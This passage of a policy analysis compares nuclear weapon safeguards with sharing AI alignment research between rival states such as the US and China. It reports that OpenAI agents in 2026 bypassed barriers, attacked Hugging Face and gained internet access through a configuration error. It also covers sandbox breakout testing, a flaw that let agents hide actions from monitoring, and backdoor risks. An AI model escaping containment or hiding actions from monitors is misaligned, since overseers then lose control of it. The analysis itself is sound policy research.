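American officials also worried that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to ready for launch. Suppose a weapon on high alert has a 1% chance of unauthorised use each year without a lock and a 0.2% chance with one. The lock makes a country safer if its weapons are already on alert. But if the country keeps its weapons in pieces, at a yearly risk of 0.05%, and puts them on alert because it now has locks, the risk quadruples to 0.2%. The Soviet Union had already deployed its weapons, so a lock could do little to raise q, while Pakistan had more scope to change how it kept its weapons.

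There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. Complexity, earlier contact, readiness and the size of the arsenal could all have mattered. The Soviet arsenal was far larger than China's or Pakistan's, so the United States had more to gain from making it safe.

Rivals later worked together on more than a simple lock. American nuclear scientists worked with Chinese colleagues from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005, on problems such as guarding nuclear material and checking that countries had disarmed. They agreed on security rules in advance and focused on procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs.

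Such relationships can be hard to maintain. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but competition between them has since derailed official engagement (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026). Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. RAND sensibly advises Washington to build similar contacts on AI now in case it needs them later, though they might not survive until then.

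### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, considered three ways the United States could respond to a country determined to build nuclear weapons. It could condemn the country and keep denying it critical materials, hoping that it would give up. It could attack the programme, or it could accept that the country would have nuclear weapons and help make them safe. But denying materials to a country that won't give up makes it more likely to build an unsafe arsenal.

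"Managing Nuclear Proliferation: Condemn, Strike, or Assist?" argues that the right American response to a country seeking or holding nuclear weapons depends on whether American preferences are "purist" or "pragmatist", and on the other country's size, relationship with the United States and tolerance for risk. The right response also depends on whether the country has yet to build a weapon, has built one but not deployed it, is deploying its weapons or has fully deployed them.

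For AI, the effect of outside help depends most on whether the rival has already deployed its system. Once a rival has deployed an AI and refuses to withdraw it, q is 1, and better control reduces expected harm for any state whose R is below D. Before that point, help may lead the rival to deploy an AI it would otherwise have held back. A state might therefore prefer to wait until after deployment to help, but an AI that already runs an army's networks may be much harder to correct. A rival that expects help after deployment also has less reason to delay deployment until its AI is safe.

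Feaver and Niou analyse a small enemy such as North Korea with a signalling game, in which each side's actions reveal something about its intentions and so influence the other side. North Korea prefers that the United States never attack, and the United States prefers that North Korea never deploy nuclear weapons. A government that wanted alignment research from another state could similarly claim that it would deploy its AI with or without help, since helping looks most attractive when deployment will happen anyway. The other state would have to decide whether to believe the claim.

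Attacking a major nuclear power is much less attractive than attacking a small country that has not yet deployed any weapons. The plans described earlier for sabotaging AI projects would carry the greater risk of attacking a major nuclear power.

### How alignment differs from a lock

Alignment is part of what makes an AI useful, because an unaligned AI may not do what its owner wants at all. A better alignment method may therefore raise R as well as p and q. In contrast, a permissive action link, which is a lock on a nuclear bomb, mostly reduces unauthorised use. It does not make the bomb more powerful, and the owner can still detonate a bomb that has no lock.

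In this respect alignment is more like a missile's guidance system. Better guidance makes the missile less likely to hit a town by mistake and more likely to destroy the air base beside the town. The country being targeted may therefore not want to share guidance technology, even though sharing it would make its own civilians safer.

A weapon's lock is also easier to test than an AI's safeguards. An engineer can enter the wrong code and see whether the weapon stays locked, but no comparable test can establish that a capable AI will remain obedient when nobody is watching. An AI might also find a way around its safeguards, which a bomb cannot do.

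Some AI safety measures restrict who can use an AI. For example, an army could require codes from two officers before an AI system could fire a weapon, or encrypt a model's weights so that a thief could not run it. Neither measure makes the AI better at planning or writing software, so helping a rival with them would be safe in many cases. But they mainly protect against people who misuse the AI. They would protect much less against an AI that was looking for a way to bypass them, as OpenAI's agents did with several barriers in 2026.

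Pakistan is therefore a more useful comparison than the Soviet Union. With Pakistan, as with AI, the important question is whether a safeguard would lead its owner to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Whether a government would deploy an AI it cannot control

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, discussed how the Chinese Communist Party might respond to AGI in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His argument for restraint is that the party is determined to stay in power and tolerates no rival organisation, so it has reason to fear an AI that could become one. The party might place its own officials in companies and government agencies to watch for systems that resist correction.

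People in the AI industry sometimes imagine future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A ruling party worried about its hold on power might see such a country as an invasion force. So the more strongly someone believes the party values power above all else, the more reason they have to expect it to be careful with an AI that could take that power away.

Official statements partly support this argument. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which calls for international cooperation on AI risks. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the danger of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A think tank under China's industry ministry also drafted voluntary safety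 commitments, which a first group of 17 companies signed, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

These statements show that Chinese officials know about the danger, but not how much advantage Beijing would give up to avoid it. The companies' commitments are voluntary, and the nuclear agreement covers only one use of AI. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver needs to trust the brakes before stepping on the accelerator. That is a good argument for safety research, but it also supports RAND's fear that better safety measures would lead China to develop AI faster.

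China's behaviour is harder to interpret. It has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale, and Chinese courts have ruled in favour of workers whom employers replaced with AI. Both could slow the country's AI companies, but refusing the chips helps China's own chipmakers, and the rulings protect jobs. These actions show that Beijing puts some goals ahead of the fastest possible AI progress, but not that it would stop for fear of losing control of AI.

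The party's fear of internal rivals could even make it deploy AI sooner. Its leaders have to worry about disloyal generals and officials, and an AI could watch or replace them. If Xi thought a general had a 10% chance of betraying him and an AI had a 5% chance, he might choose the AI. That could be a terrible mistake, because the general could probably turn only his own army against him, while copies of the same AI might fail everywhere at once.

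Competition adds to the pressure, because a government that expects its rival to deploy soon may decide that an unreliable AI is better than none, particularly if it is already behind. Chinese and American leaders could each reason this way about the other's AI. In the opening example, the cautious government changes its mind once it thinks it would lose more than 20 units by holding back, even if its opinion of its own AI stays the same.

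Officials can prevent a dangerous deployment only if they hear about the danger. In an authoritarian state, people who report problems risk being called troublemakers, especially when their superiors want quick results. Suppose four levels of officials separate an engineer from the leader, and each passes on a serious warning 80% of the time. The warning would then reach the leader about 41% of the time. If each level passed it on half the time, that would fall to about 6%.

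Secrecy can make an accident more likely, as it did at Chernobyl. Soviet specialists knew before 1986 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of that type of reactor, but they did not properly warn the plant's operators. A similar failure in a Chinese AI project might stay hidden because the authorities have punished people for publicising real problems. An engineer would have to report it privately, which would help only if somebody senior was willing to listen.

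China's record with other dangerous technologies is better than this account suggests. Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research through a fellowship, that China had a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often led the world on measures of safety. An authoritarian government can evidently build institutions that find and correct faults.

These successes may not carry over to advanced AI. Airlines and power stations use mature technologies, and China could learn from decades of accidents and safety rules elsewhere. The most dangerous failures of AI systems may not have happened yet. Ding's evidence is a good reason not to assume that Chinese officials would ignore a known fault, but it is a weaker guide to how they would handle one that nobody yet understands.

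A Chinese planner has to ask the same questions about the United States, where private companies make many of the decisions. An American engineer can warn journalists or Congress more easily than a Chinese engineer could warn the public. But the companies have to satisfy investors, who put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, compared with about $12 billion of private investment in China. The difference is a rough measure of the commercial pressure, though it leaves out Chinese government spending.

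### What American companies did after control failed

The incidents of 2026 give some direct evidence of how developers behave after losing control of an AI system. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By September it was again training its most capable models, and one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the model and paused that training.

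The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it fixed. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

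The discovery also shows how safety research can help attackers, because the information people need to repair their software can also be used to break into systems that nobody has repaired yet. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without realising it was a security risk, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger.

OpenAI's repairs may not have been enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

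These events partly support the case for restraint, because OpenAI stopped valuable work after a failure that had done little damage. But it restarted within weeks, once it believed its defences were good enough. Better safeguards made the company more willing to continue, much as RAND would predict. They may also have made the training safer. OpenAI would probably have resumed eventually even if it hadn't found all the flaws.

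Developers have been less willing to stop before anything goes wrong. In 2023 a letter signed by many prominent people called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading companies did not pause. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Stopping after a small failure is useful, but if a superintelligence failed, people might be unable to stop it.

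The incidents also show that the definition of q is too narrow. OpenAI's agents caused harm during testing and training, before the company released the models to customers. A government could therefore keep an AI out of its army and civil service and still let it escape from a laboratory. A state estimating q needs to count the chance that a rival trains and tests an AI without adequate safeguards, as well as the chance that it officially deploys one.

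For a planner in Beijing, OpenAI's behaviour suggests that withholding safety research probably wouldn't keep American AI out of use for long. That makes q fairly high even without Chinese help, which strengthens the case for raising p if R is below D. OpenAI's behaviour is much weaker evidence about a secret military project or about Chinese companies, which face different pressures. A general, for example, may fear that even a short pause would lose a war, whereas a company can announce a pause and return to work a few weeks later.

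### Which research is safer to share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on safety research. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, or help the rival catch up with the leader. It might reveal other national secrets, for example if researchers had to describe a country's power grid to study how an AI could attack it. A partner could also use the work to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

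Backdoors are a realistic worry for both the giver and the recipient of safety software. Intelligence agencies have interfered with international encryption standards, so Beijing would have reason to inspect any safety software from Washington. The open competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard is a better model, because cryptographers around the world could look for weaknesses in the proposals before people relied on them.

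Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to several areas of technical work and judge two of them less challenging for rivals to share.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States may promote standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
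| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner may use it to develop dangerous systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing whether an AI can carry out cyberattacks | The test may reveal secrets or help a partner improve its AI | More challenging |

Verification mostly confirms existing claims, so it need not improve a rival's AI. Protocols can be even safer if they record what both sides already know. Evaluation techniques can be riskier to share. For example, researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" could greatly improve its results on many tasks. This helps testers find out what a model can do, but a rival can use it immediately to get better work out of its own models.

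The risk of sharing work varies widely within each area. A test for false or biased answers is much less sensitive to share than one for cyberattacks, and software for organising tests may reveal little about the tests themselves. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals against all cooperation on evaluations or infrastructure.

RAND is more cautious about technical work and prefers cooperation on matters such as risk management, incident reporting and agreed danger thresholds. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force when it wrote required some form of it. Cooperation on these subjects could still make a rival more confident about using AI, but it is less likely to reveal important technical methods.

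Cooperation on the lower-risk subjects leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Verification can show that a rival has kept a promise to limit training, but it does not make the rival's AI obey its makers. Nor does a shared definition of an incident, so neither does much to raise p directly. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess new alignment methods as a separate area. They also leave the study of cooperation's benefits in each area to future research, so a subject may look attractive in their analysis mainly because sharing it would change very little.

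Work on supervising AI could have a larger effect. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly test the systems that monitor and control AI while avoiding some of the risks of jointly testing the AI models themselves. Better monitoring could help a rival catch an agent that had started attacking outsiders, which would raise p or reduce D. But a rival with better monitoring might also deploy more agents.

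The formula can describe the likely effects of different kinds of help. These are judgments about typical cases, and a particular method could have different effects.

| What a state shares | Effect on p | Effect on q | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that makes AI follow instructions better | Rises | Probably rises | Probably rises |
| A monitor that catches disobedient agents | Rises if people act on its alerts | May rise | May rise slightly |
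| Evidence that a training method produces deceptive AI | Rises if the rival changes its method | Falls if the rival delays deployment | Little change |
| A way to verify limits on training | Little direct change | Falls if both states accept the limits | Little change |

Sharing evidence that AI is dangerous is especially useful to a state that fears its rival's intentions, because the evidence gives the rival a reason to stop without helping it build an obedient AI. The rival may suspect that the warning is an attempt to slow it down. To address this, the state could share enough detail for the rival's own scientists to repeat the experiments behind the warning, provided the detail did not teach them how to build a more capable system.
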